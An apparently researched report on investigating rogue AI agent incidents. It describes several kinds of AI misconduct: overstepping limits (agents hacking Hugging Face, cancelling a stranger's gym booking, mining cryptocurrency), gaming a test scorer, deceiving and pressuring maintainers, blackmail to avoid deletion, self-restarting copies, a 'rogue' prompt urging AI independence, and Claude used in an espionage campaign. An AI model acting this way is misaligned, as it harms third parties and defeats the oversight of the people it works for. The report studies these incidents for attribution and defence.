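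METR's team had AI agents label the apparent motives of 100 attackers that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives for each:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Shared computing infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
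| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check the labels in detail, so the smaller differences mean little. But nearly all the agents had a reason connected with passing the test.

METR checked between 10 and 30 transcripts and found that agents often acknowledged that their conduct was unintended. It found no agent that had concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

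A few agents held back. One declined to take part. Another avoided rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. When an agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person, and the first dropped it. These exceptions suggest that the agents could apply ethical limits but usually chose not to. METR searched all the transcripts and found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did.

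This evidence supports grade three, conduct against known limits. The instructions set a limit, and the agents referred to it in their reasoning and crossed it to get a pass. The case for grade four is weaker. It rests on the argument that OpenAI wanted genuine break-ins and the agents replaced that aim with a good score. But a score has no use outside the test, so the agents were cheating at their assignment rather than dropping it for a project of their own.

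The better evidence for grade four is that some agents hurt their own chances to help others. Several set up scripts to send information about the scorer to the message board after the agents had shut down. Others tried to crash the software they were supposed to break into, to see whether a weaker version would replace it. Some of these agents had little to lose, because they had already seen a calculated flag and expected the scorer to disqualify them. The agent that first proposed the reporting scripts deleted its own before submitting because it decided the risk to its task was too high. One OpenAI researcher pointed out that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, and agents may have taken requests on the board as instructions. A habit of helping other agents pass a test is also very different from an aim that would continue after the test.

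METR's team could not carry out the last two steps of the procedure. Nearly all the agents ran on OpenAI's unreleased prototype, which the investigators could not run. They therefore could not test whether agents with solvable tasks would have attacked, or whether one sentence forbidding attacks on outside companies would have prevented the attack. They also could not see what the agents would have done after getting what they wanted, because a large share of the agents on the board, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July. An outside process probably killed them.

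The terms agreed with OpenAI also did not cover how the conduct arose in training or whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR considers both questions part of a full investigation, which could take weeks or months.

### Four cases with thinner records

Few incidents will leave investigators with 1,300 transcripts. The following four are probably closer to what they would have in the first days of an outbreak, when any grade has to be provisional.

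An Australian man named Andrew asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent program running on Anthropic's Claude, to get him into a gym class. The agent found a flaw that let it book further ahead than the gym's software was supposed to allow (Sharma, 2026, *AI agent hacks gym booking system*). Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the agent's reply that it had tested the idea by cancelling the place of the person at the front. Andrew asked it to reverse this, but it could not (Bonk, 2026, *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*).

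Sharma rightly stresses that Andrew never asked for anyone's removal, but he did ask about jumping the queue. The agent chose how to pursue a goal he had given it, so this is grade two. The wording also matters, because he asked whether something was possible and the agent responded by doing part of it. An investigator could easily test this by building a mock booking site and varying the request. If the agent stopped cancelling other people's places when the user added "without affecting anyone else", its conduct would look like a careless reading of the request. If it carried on, the case would move up to grade three.

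The UK AI Security Institute's incident is harder to grade. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge on simulated networks, using seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet between 25 and 28 July. In the worst sequence, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

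AISI told the agents to solve the challenge and gave them internet access. It neither told them to deceive anyone nor prohibited it. In several runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the intended scope. The faulty prompt does not fully explain the agents' conduct, because they also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

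Without an explicit limit, the grade depends on what the agent recognised. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the agent reasoning that "GitHub", which hosted the project, "is genuinely real". But the agent also appears to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise. When another user called the code malicious, it denied wrongdoing and replaced the code with a new version, claiming to have fixed an accident. It looks as if the agent knew it was doing wrong, but a hired security tester would also hide from the people being tested. Hiding from AISI, its own user, would be much stronger evidence that it knew. AISI describes its analysis of what the agent believed as mixed so far, so grade two is the safer reading, but grade three is a serious possibility.

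The case of Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the Python charting library Matplotlib, shows how much attribution can depend on missing instructions. In February 2026 an account running on OpenClaw offered a small improvement to the library's code. Willison (2026) recounts that Shambaugh rejected it and the account replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice. Lynch and colleagues describe the post as an attempt to coerce him into reversing the decision.

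If the agent's owner had told it to get code accepted by open-source projects, the attack on Shambaugh was a harmful means to that end, and grade two fits. But people can also give such agents standing instructions about character and manner. If the owner had told the agent to retaliate against anyone who rejected its work, the attack would be ordered harm. If the owner had told it to respect maintainers' decisions, and it had acknowledged that instruction, the attack would be grade three. The blog post would read the same in every case, so a reporter covering a similar attack should ask the owner for the complete instruction files and evidence of when they were last changed.

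The ROME incident is the best real candidate for grade four. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by researchers affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, describes ROME, an agent model. The team was training it by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, when a firewall flagged a burst of suspicious traffic from the training servers, including signs of cryptocurrency mining. They first treated it as a conventional security incident, likely caused by a misconfigured network or an outside intruder. That was sensible, since criminals often hijack servers to mine cryptocurrency.

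The alerts recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs. When the team compared the alert times with its training records, it found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with periods when the agent was using tools and running code. The agent had diverted processors to cryptocurrency mining and, in one instance, had opened a connection to an outside machine that could have let someone bypass the firewall. Neither action was requested in any prompt or needed for the assigned tasks.

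Mining that serves no assigned task cannot be a means of carrying out an order, so only grade four remains. Mining could also help an agent pay its own running costs. But the researchers infer what drove the agent from its actions. Their account quotes none of its reasoning and does not say who would have received the coins. They call the conduct an instrumental side effect of training but do not identify the goal it served. A model trained on large amounts of code might also reproduce a familiar sequence of commands without pursuing any goal. Investigators could have learned more by blocking the mining and watching whether the agent looked for another way to mine, or by checking whether it tried to spend the proceeds.

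### Whether the prompt holds all the intent

Sceptics may object that an AI system has no intent of its own, so any intent in an incident must come from whoever wrote the prompt. Higgins's claim that AI cannot take independent actions suggests a similar view. If the objection were right, investigators could skip most of the procedure and would only have to find the prompt and its author.

Past cases give the sceptics considerable support. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* collects ten cases of alarming behaviour that had more innocent explanations, and in several the explanation was the wording of the instructions. Some models disabled a shutdown mechanism while solving maths problems, even though they had been told to allow shutdown. They stopped once researchers made clear which instruction took priority. In another experiment, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people in 86% of runs when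 it faced deletion. The rate fell to 18% after researchers removed an instruction to consider what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals.

The blackmail result also exposes a weakness in the objection. The instruction that made so much difference did not mention blackmail, and nearly a fifth of runs included blackmail even without that instruction. A prompt can lead to conduct that the person who wrote it did not request or foresee, because the model has to rely on its training for whatever the prompt leaves open.

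Keeping the prompt fixed and changing the model is a more direct test. Lynch and colleagues ran their sabotage scenario 20 times on each of twelve models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of its runs and hid the interference in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 secretly interfered once, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs. The model therefore made a large difference. If all the intent had been in the prompt, the models should have behaved much more alike. The results don't measure how often any of these models would sabotage real work, because the scenario was artificial, Gemini often remarked that it might be a test, and the researchers had adjusted the set-up partly by trying it on Gemini.

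AISI's runs support the same conclusion, though less clearly, because some prompts were faulty. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, while the other five models took none in the remaining 44.

The objection is therefore wrong about where the agents' conduct comes from, but it is a useful rule for investigators. Nobody should conclude that agents have aims of their own before reading their instructions and testing how small changes to those instructions affect their behavior.

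An outbreak might offer investigators a natural version of the same test if some copies had switched to a different model while keeping the launcher's original prompt. Similar behaviour in the two groups would suggest that the prompt was driving it, while a sharp difference would point to the models. The comparison would work only while the original prompt survived. Agents at level 4 on Qu and colleagues' scale could rewrite their standing instructions along with their code. After enough revisions, a copy's instructions might contain nothing its launcher wrote, and finding them would no longer reveal what any person had intended.

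## Testing the crime, prank and foreign-attack accounts

When nobody can recover a launcher's instructions, investigators have to infer the launcher's purpose from other evidence, such as where the money went, what people said in public and which machines the agents attacked first. Supporters of the crime, prank and foreign-attack accounts will each find something there that fits. But a finding $E$ favours crime over a prank, for example, only if it is more likely in a crime than in a prank. The strength of the evidence is the ratio of the two probabilities:

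$$\frac{P(E \mid \text{crime})}{P(E \mid \text{prank})}$$

If a finding is about equally likely under two accounts, it does not help investigators choose between them. They will rarely have exact numbers, but estimating both probabilities helps them avoid the common mistake of asking only whether a finding fits the account they already believe.

### Crime

According to the crime account, somebody released the agents to make money. Police would find this explanation familiar, and AI developers would welcome it because a criminal would take most of the blame. If it is right, proceeds should eventually reach a person. If the agents earned far more than they spent for many months and nobody took any of the money, that would be strong evidence against the account.

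An outbreak could look like a criminal scheme no matter who launched it, because self-sustaining agents may steal what they need and keep their funds in cryptocurrency wallets with no name attached. When ROME mined cryptocurrency, its developers first suspected that an outsider had broken in.

Lawful agents already have similar finances. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a paper on agents whose owners die, describes people putting agents on cryptocurrency networks to trade, sell analysis or issue tokens. Each agent pays for its own model and storage. Its owner holds the keys and takes the surplus, which nobody collects if the owner disappears.

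So investigators should follow the surplus. Over any period, the agents' revenue $R$ has to go somewhere:

$$R = C_{\text{op}} + G + \Delta B + W$$

$C_{\text{op}}$ is their running cost, $G$ is what they spend on starting new copies, $\Delta B$ is the change in their own balances, and $W$ is what people withdraw. The agents would have revenue and running costs under every account of the outbreak. Only $W$ bears directly on whether somebody is making money from them, and investigators can often estimate it from public cryptocurrency ledgers.

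In the first weeks, a $W$ of zero is only weak evidence against a criminal owner, who might let the population grow before taking anything. The balance could grow with or without an owner, because Qu and colleagues expect even ownerless agents to hold reserves against bad luck.

The launcher may also profit without receiving any payment from the agents' wallets. Mirai, a network of hijacked devices, caused large internet outages in 2016. Its creators made some of their money directly from the network. Gizmodo reports that they used it for click fraud, rented it out and extorted website owners. According to the US broadcaster PBS, they also attacked rival hosts of the video game Minecraft, hoping to win customers for their own servers or for a service that protected against such attacks. Income from those customers would have looked like ordinary sales. An outbreak's launcher could similarly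 buy a cryptocurrency token linked to the agents and sell it once the news had pushed up the price.

A withdrawal does not prove that the launch was a crime for profit, because a prankster who finds a full wallet might also empty it, as might a thief who had nothing to do with the launch.

A wallet also doesn't show that the agents have escaped human control. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the two fields, points out that a wallet doesn't make an agent more intelligent or harder to shut down. Some agents seek money because an operator has set them a challenge. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, Schneier prints a message from a self-described Claude agent that had a rented server and 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10. Its rules forbade forging documents or using its operator's identity. If the message is accurate, somebody was running an experiment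 and is unlikely to have done it for a few dollars of profit.

### Prank

According to the prank account, somebody released the agents for amusement, curiosity or attention. This explanation would benefit the launcher, because courts and the public tend to be more lenient with pranksters than with extortionists. It would also benefit anyone who wanted to play down the danger. Most pranks need an audience, so investigators should look for boasting, a published kit or theatrical instructions. The account fits poorly if the launcher told nobody, hid carefully and collected money or documents.

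ChaosGPT looked like a prank. In 2023, a user of Auto-GPT, an early program for turning a language model into an agent, told the program to destroy humanity, establish global dominance and attain immortality, then posted a video of the results. Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to 'Destroy Humanity'* describes the agent searching the web for destructive weapons and settling on a Soviet nuclear bomb. It tried to recruit a second agent, which replied that it was interested only in peace. ChaosGPT's only effect on the world was two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

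Many more people mistook posts on Moltbook, the network for AI agents, for signs of an emerging machine intelligence. Within days of its opening on 28 January 2026, its agents appeared to be founding a religion, discussing their own consciousness and publishing manifestos against humanity. But 404 Media found that an exposed database let anyone take control of any agent on the site and post as it. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers at the security company Wiz could also alter existing posts, so an outsider could have planted instructions for other agents to read.

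Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate the agents that people were steering from those that ran by themselves. Most Moltbook agents used OpenClaw, which wakes an agent at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more. A person who steps in to demand a post breaks the rhythm. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation:

$$\text{CoV} = \frac{\sigma}{\mu}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average gap between an account's posts and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of those gaps. Li treated a value below 0.5 as a sign of an agent running on its own schedule and a value above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were below 0.5, 54.8% were above 1 and 29.9% were in between.

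Li also traced six viral themes, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent. The consciousness posts, the religion and the cryptocurrency promotion all began with irregular accounts. The first anti-human manifesto came from an ambiguous account. Li attributes the anti-human theme to people mainly because it fell from 0.43% of posts to 0.06% after a 44-hour shutdown, when owners had to log their agents back in.

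This is good evidence that the viral posts were not a spontaneous uprising, but weaker evidence that people wrote them. Irregular posting can have other causes, such as unreliable hosting. Li is also inconsistent about the shutdown, saying in one place that irregular accounts returned first because every agent needed a manual login, and in another that regular agents returned first because they needed none. Whoever wrote the alarming posts, they were unrepresentative. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, found 21 times as much pro-human as anti-human sentiment on the site.

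The timing of an agent's activity could help investigators tell whether somebody was still directing it. It would not reveal a prankster who wrote one theatrical prompt and left the agent to run on schedule. Schneier (2026), in *On Moltbook*, quotes MIT Technology Review's judgement that even the posts bots wrote were "more puppetry than autonomy", because people had set the bots up and prompted them.

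After the Hugging Face intrusion, a GitHub user called thooton released "rogue", a program that lets anyone carry out this kind of puppetry. Its introduction recounts the intrusion and the split between observers who saw a near-takeover and those who saw propaganda, followed by the line "There's only one way to find out!" The program starts an agent with long instructions to act as an independent "Rogue", increase the number and welfare of rogue AIs, earn its own upkeep and set up copies that do not depend on it. The instructions also include a statement that AI models have a right to exist and a warning that another supposed Rogue may be "simply a human in disguise".

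An agent following these instructions would be obeying whoever launched it when it demanded freedom from human supervision, but a reporter could easily conclude that it had developed goals of its own. Investigators should therefore search public code libraries for text that matches agents' statements before drawing conclusions about the agents' aims.

A match would still not identify the launcher, because anyone could have run the program, including a criminal who wanted to look like a prankster. It would not settle the motive either. The introduction reads like a joke, but the instructions are detailed and make an earnest case for AI rights. A launcher who sincerely believed that case would not be a prankster, a profiteer or a foreign agent, so investigators should not assume that the three accounts cover every possibility. The program has only one star on GitHub, where users star projects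 to bookmark them, so it seems to have attracted little interest.

### Whether a prank would be harmless

Many agents launched as a prank would probably stall, waiting for instructions. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues) describes a two-week study in early 2026 in which twenty researchers interacted with OpenClaw agents that had email accounts and wide control over their own machines. People initiated most of the agents' actions. The agents rarely used the scheduling features that would have let them work alone, and they kept asking for detailed instructions even when told to act autonomously.

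A prankster may also be easier to deal with than a criminal or a spy. After an agent published an attack on the Matplotlib maintainer Scott Shambaugh, its operator came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment, Shambaugh reports in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. Someone who launched an outbreak and then came forward might give investigators the original prompt and the keys to the first server, which could save them weeks.

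That case also shows that an agent launched playfully can still do harm. According to The Decoder, the operator said they had neither ordered the agent's post attacking Shambaugh nor read it before publication. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* depended on people but also did damage. One disabled its owner's email program to protect a secret that a stranger had told it.

Agents may also make themselves harder to remove than the launcher intended. Twice in the worm experiment, Guan and colleagues saw an agent set up a new copy to restart automatically if somebody stopped it. Nobody had asked for this, and it did not count towards success. The agent seems to have inferred this step from the general aim of keeping a copy running.

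The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* rightly argued in 2023 that ChaosGPT was harmless because it lacked the intelligence and the means to do damage. It also warned that once somebody builds a system that can cause severe harm, a single person could direct it to do so. Air and colleagues' replication tests suggest that a prankster in 2026 has far more capable agents to work with. Whether the launcher meant the launch as a joke matters for sentencing, and perhaps for how quickly they help officials, but officials should base their response on what the agents can do.

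### Foreign attack

According to the foreign-attack account, a state or a group working for one released the agents. Companies whose systems failed would gain from this explanation, because being breached by a foreign intelligence service is less embarrassing than being breached by a student. So would politicians who already wanted a harder line against that state. If the account is right, the agents' targets and timing should serve the state's interests. The account would look doubtful if the agents spread indiscriminately, damaged the suspected state's own networks and sent nothing useful to anyone, although this could also happen if a state lost control of its agents.

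In February 1998, in a case known as Solar Sunrise, intruders broke into at least 11 unclassified US military computer systems over about three weeks. Their targets and timing misled the US government about who was responsible, because the US was sending some 2,000 Marines to the Persian Gulf during a dispute with Iraq over weapons inspections. The National Security Archive (2023), which published documents from the case, explains that investigators also traced the intruders through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates that was one of the few gateways into Iraq. The deputy defence secretary called the intrusions the most organised and systematic attack the Pentagon had seen.

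The intruders were two teenagers in California, guided by an Israeli teenager, Ehud Tenenbaum. He later received six months of community service, according to The Register's *Solar Sunrise hacker ‘Analyzer’ escapes jail*.

Each clue fit an Iraqi attack, but none was very unlikely if Iraq wasn't involved. US military computers attract hackers of every kind, and hackers routinely go through other people's machines to hide their location. The intrusions also involved computers at Harvard, which were no better evidence of who was responsible than the provider in the Emirates.

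A National Security Agency hacker had a better test, which was to ask whether a state would have attacked this way. He had planned a similar operation for a possible military exercise, and the real one struck him as meandering and almost pointless, according to BRG's *Nervous System*. His test would be less reliable in an outbreak, because even agents that a state had launched might wander, as OpenAI's did when they attacked Hugging Face.

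In 2016, the size of Mirai made it seem plausible that a state was behind it. It had infected hundreds of thousands of devices, such as security cameras, and its attacks exceeded 1.1 terabits of traffic per second, more than 20 times the capacity of a 50-gigabit network that had worried researchers months earlier. On 21 October, shortly before the US presidential election, an attack using a version of Mirai hit Dyn, a company that helped direct internet traffic. Twitter, Amazon and PayPal became unreachable or unreliable for hours. Computerworld reports that the authorities initially feared a hostile state was responsible, and PBS reports that one leading expert thought a state might have created Mirai.

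Three young men in the Minecraft business wrote the code and published it in September, so other people could use it. The Open University notes that there was no convincing evidence that the two authors it names carried out the attack on Dyn. Four years after the attack, someone who had been a juvenile at the time pleaded guilty over it. The Justice Department's *Individual Pleads Guilty to Participating in Internet-of-Things Cyberattack in 2016* says that this person and others had been trying to knock Sony's PlayStation Network offline. Investigators who judged the attackers' purpose by the list of victims would have got it badly wrong. In an outbreak, the list would be an even poorer guide, because agents would spread wherever they could get in. Investigators should therefore concentrate on the first few targets.

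Some officials and analysts avoided the mistake. Four days after the attack on Dyn, the US intelligence chief, James Clapper, said that it appeared to be the work of a "non-state actor". The Washington Times (2016) quotes him as saying he would not want to be "conclusively definitive" about it. A group calling itself New World Hackers had claimed responsibility, but nobody could verify the claim, according to Federal Times (2016). Anyone can claim an attack after the news breaks, so a claim is useful evidence only if it includes details that only the launcher could have known.

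These two memorable mistakes do not show that suspicions of foreign attack are usually wrong. States do use AI agents for hacking, and Anthropic reported in 2025 that a Chinese state group had used Claude this way.

### False flags and Chinese models

A *false flag* is evidence that an attacker plants to make somebody else look responsible. Judging by the published documents, the Solar Sunrise teenagers were not trying to frame Iraq. But a launcher who wanted to frame a country could easily do so with agents, by renting the first server there, choosing targets that its government dislikes and telling the agents to write their notes in its language. A state could also disguise its operation as a prank by using a public kit and inventing a hacker group to take the credit.

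For this reason, investigators should give more weight to evidence that would have been hard to plant. Payments from a known government contractor, or a server that the same state's hackers had used privately for years, would be much harder to fake than a note in Russian.

The nationality of a freely available model is almost worthless as evidence of the launcher's nationality, though a Chinese model would attract immediate suspicion. Shapira and colleagues, most of them at American universities, ran four of their six agents on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, because it was good at coding and agent tasks. Air and colleagues also used a Chinese model, Qwen, in their experiments. An American criminal, a European prankster and a Chinese intelligence officer could all choose the same free model for the same reason, so its use is about equally likely under each account. An unpublished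 Chinese model would be stronger evidence because very few people could have obtained it. Investigators would have good reason to question its developer, though a thief might have stolen the weights.

The findings below differ in how well they separate the three accounts.

| Finding | Crime | Prank | Foreign attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money repeatedly moves from the agents to one person | Strong support | Counts against, unless the prankster turned to profit | Weak evidence against, since a state may let hired criminals keep the proceeds |
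| For many months, all income goes on upkeep and new copies | Counts against, unless the launcher profits elsewhere | Fits | Fits |
| Before the outbreak became public, somebody boasted of it with details that match the first machine | Unlikely | Strong support | Unlikely, unless planted |
| Somebody claims responsibility after the news breaks | Little weight | Little weight | Little weight |
| The original instructions are theatrical or match a public kit | Possible as a disguise | Moderate support | Possible as a disguise |
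| Agents send selected government documents to one place and nobody demands payment | Possible, if the launcher means to sell them | Unlikely | Moderate support |
| The first targets and the timing suit a particular state | Possible by chance | Possible by chance, as in Solar Sunrise | Moderate support |
| Payments or private servers match that state's earlier operations | Possible, if the state's hackers also work for themselves | Unlikely | Strong support |
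| The agents run on a Chinese open-weight model | No help | No help | No help |
| The outbreak is very large | No help | No help | No help |

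## Checking security firms' claims about AI-run attacks

If an outbreak began, the first detailed account would probably come from a security company that sells protection against such outbreaks. Officials and reporters would have to decide how much of that account to believe before anyone else had evidence.

### Why the first account often comes from a seller

Security firms see attacks early because customers pay them to watch networks and clean up after break-ins. Their researchers also search VirusTotal, a website where anyone can upload a suspicious file, and look for servers that attackers have carelessly left open. Antoniuk (2026), in *Kazakhstan-linked hackers used AI agent to spy on Central Asian governments*, reports that the Singapore firm CloudSEK found an exposed server belonging to Silent Lynx, an espionage group. The server held stolen government documents and records of an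 operator directing an AI agent.

A victim can see the commands that reach its machines, but only the developer of a closed model can see the prompts behind them. Forrester's *Anthropic Catches Attackers Using Agents In The Act* treats AI companies' disclosures as important for this reason.

These companies also profit when people worry about AI attacks. In less than three months of 2025, Google, Anthropic and the Slovak security firm ESET each announced a "first" in AI-assisted hacking. ESET's announcement ended with praise for its own "AI-native" products. The sales motive tends to affect which findings a firm publishes, how broadly it uses a word like "autonomous" and whether the headline includes the cautions. It rarely leads a firm to invent an attack, so readers should check the wording of a claim before they suspect fraud.

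| Question | What to look for |
|---|---|
| What does "AI-powered" or "autonomous" mean here? | Whether a person asked a chatbot for help, a program called a model while it ran, or an agent chose its own steps |
| Which steps did people take? | Who picked the targets, approved the break-ins and decided what to steal |
| Did the firm publish technical indicators? | File fingerprints, network addresses and other traces that outsiders can look for on their own systems |
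| Did the code run against real victims? | A victim or a victim's logs, and not just a sample in a malware collection |
| Who confirmed it, and which part? | Somebody with separate evidence about the detail in dispute |
| What is the comparison? | What the same attackers could have done with ordinary hacking tools |

A firm may have good reasons not to answer a question, such as a victim's privacy or a police investigation. The missing answer should still lower confidence in that part of the claim.

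### Malware that calls a language model

On 27 August 2025 ESET (2025) announced that it had discovered PromptLock, the first known AI-powered ransomware. Ransomware is malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment. ESET found samples of PromptLock on VirusTotal. The program used gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to write scripts that searched a computer's files, copied some out and encrypted them.

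ESET published fingerprints of seven PromptLock samples and said it had not seen the program in real attacks. It thought PromptLock was a proof of concept or unfinished. But ESET added in its press release that "the threat it represents is very real", and TechRadar, in *The first AI-powered ransomware has been spotted*, promised to explain "why we should all be worried".

The samples came from New York University. According to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, the doctoral candidate Md Raz and colleagues had built the program to show that language models could carry out a complete attack. In *Ransomware 3.0* (2025), they acknowledge that the prototype could not persist on a machine or spread to others. An outbreak would need both abilities. OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025) classes the case as a hazard rather than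 an incident because it harmed nobody.

ESET added a correction on 3 September but maintained that PromptLock was the first known AI-powered ransomware. The claim is defensible if "ransomware" means a program with certain abilities, though most readers would have taken it to mean a criminal's tool.

The Bitcoin address in the program's instructions had suggested from the start that criminals were not behind it. ESET itself noted that the address was reportedly linked to Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous creator. An extortionist would normally use an address they could collect from. Investigators who find a strange sample early in an outbreak should ask university and AI safety laboratories whether it is theirs.

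PromptLock turned up again on 5 November, in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025). Google announced that attackers were no longer using AI only to work faster and had begun deploying "novel AI-enabled malware in active operations". It listed five examples:

| Malware | What the language model does | Google's status |
|---|---|---|
| FruitShell | Nothing; the malware carries text meant to fool AI-based security tools | Observed in operations |
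| PromptFlux | Gemini, Google's own model, rewrites the malware's code to help it avoid antivirus software | Experimental |
| PromptLock | Writes scripts that search, copy and encrypt files | Experimental |
| PromptSteal | Writes commands that collect documents and system information | Observed in operations |
| QuietVault | AI tools already on the victim's machine search it for passwords and other secrets | Observed in operations |

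Google's listing labelled PromptLock a proof of concept but did not mention that it was university research. Headline writers drew opposite conclusions from the same report. Axios published *AI-powered malware is here* (2025), while ITPro published *Google says you shouldn't worry about AI malware*.

*AI Autopsy* (O'Flaherty, 2025) collected the objections. Tony Gee, a security consultant, called the discoveries "pretty minor". He cited the researcher Marcus Hutchins, who argued that the PromptFlux malware relies on Gemini to evade antivirus software, but that Gemini lacks the knowledge to do this. Google had already conceded that PromptFlux could not break into anything in its current state. Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, answered that even experimental malware was "a step forward from hypothetical".

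David Sancho of the security company Trend Micro argued that malware of this kind is fragile because it depends on somebody else's service, and Google had already cut off the access keys. But he wrongly described all the samples as calling Gemini. PromptSteal used Qwen through Hugging Face, and PromptLock ran its open-weight model locally, so Google could not disable either by cutting off access to Gemini.

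PromptSteal was the strongest evidence in the report because it had real victims and a second source. A Russian state hacking group known as APT28 used it against Ukraine, and Ukraine's computer emergency response team had reported the same malware under another name. The model contributed little, however. The malware sent it fixed prompts requesting commands to copy documents into a folder, then ran whatever came back. A competent programmer could have written those commands in minutes. Google was right that hackers in live operations had used malware that calls a model, but this malware was far from autonomous. By February, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) was again describing the "productivity gains" that attackers got from AI.

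### A percentage without a method

Outsiders could at least examine the PromptLock file. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, an April 2025 working paper by Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, instead offered a statistic, describing 80% of ransomware attacks as "AI-driven" in its subtitle. Two of the paper's four authors were at the MIT Sloan School of Management, and two worked for Safe Security, a company that sells cybersecurity software.

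Five months later, *When Ransomware Meets AI* (Sivesind, 2025) repeated the exact figure, 80.83% of about 2,800 incidents, and assured readers that it "isn't theoretical". The figure means little if nobody knows what was counted as "AI-driven", however precise it looks. The term could cover both a gang that used a chatbot to translate one email and a gang whose agents ran a whole attack.

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher who monitors many ransomware groups, objected that the paper, without evidence, described nearly all the major ones as using AI. Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* reports that the paper also included malware projects inactive for years, and that specialists could not tell how the researchers had decided AI was involved. Hutchins also mocked the paper's methods, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*.

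Beaumont also compared the claim with findings from real incidents, which the paper had not done. In a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, he pointed out that companies responding to these incidents mostly find familiar causes, such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices. MIT Sloan withdrew the paper and gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title. The critics were right, because the paper offered no sample to test and no named victim to ask, so its claim depended entirely on a method that did not support it.

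### An espionage campaign run through Claude

On 13 November 2025, Anthropic published a much more serious claim. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes how a group that Anthropic identified as Chinese and state-sponsored used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful break-ins and estimated that AI had done 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

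The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and they split each attack into small jobs that looked harmless on their own. Claude then mapped networks, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data. People chose the targets, approved the move from scanning to attack, authorised the use of stolen credentials and decided what to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

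The 80 to 90% figure therefore depends on what one counts. In that example, humans accounted for between about 1% and 14% of the time but a far larger share of the important decisions. Anthropic cited the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity, but did not explain how it turned them into a percentage. The pace is good evidence that no person was typing each command, since Claude sustained several operations per second at its peak.

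Critics responded within days:

- Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no technical indicators and that the techniques were all off-the-shelf, as CyberScoop reported.
- Daniel Card, another security researcher, called the report "a marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*.
- Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get models to do what nobody else could.
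- Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher and supporter of open models, accused Anthropic of using "dubious studies" to have open-source models "regulated out of existence". The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes the accusation.

Beaumont's first complaint was fully justified. Anthropic published no indicators, named no victims and gave no evidence for attributing the attack to China, so defenders could not search their own systems for the same attackers and reporters had no victims to contact. His second complaint was accurate but did not contradict Anthropic. Anthropic had itself said the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools, and its claim was about who operated them.

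Anthropic's account of the deception, in which each small job looked legitimate on its own, partly answers Tentler. Card and LeCun criticized Anthropic's motives, but those can't settle whether the attack happened. A simple advertisement would probably have left out Anthropic's admission that Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them, for instance by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work.

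The argument stalled because only Anthropic held the logs. Ten months later, Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) described AI directly carrying out or coordinating most of the operations it covered. Those behind the operations ranged from state services to lone individuals. The report fits the earlier account but doesn't independently confirm it, because both come from the same company.

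### Tracing the Taiwan claim to its source

In August 2026, news sites reported that a swarm of open-source AI agents had stolen more than 2,500 personnel records from a government in the Asia-Pacific. The detailed accounts originated with one company, Dream, an Israeli firm that sells cyber defence to governments. Blanchard and Satter (2026), in *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign*, report that Dream described the attack in a blog post on 12 August without naming the country. The Financial Times, which Dream had briefed first, identified the targets as Taiwanese. Dream declined Reuters' request for its data.

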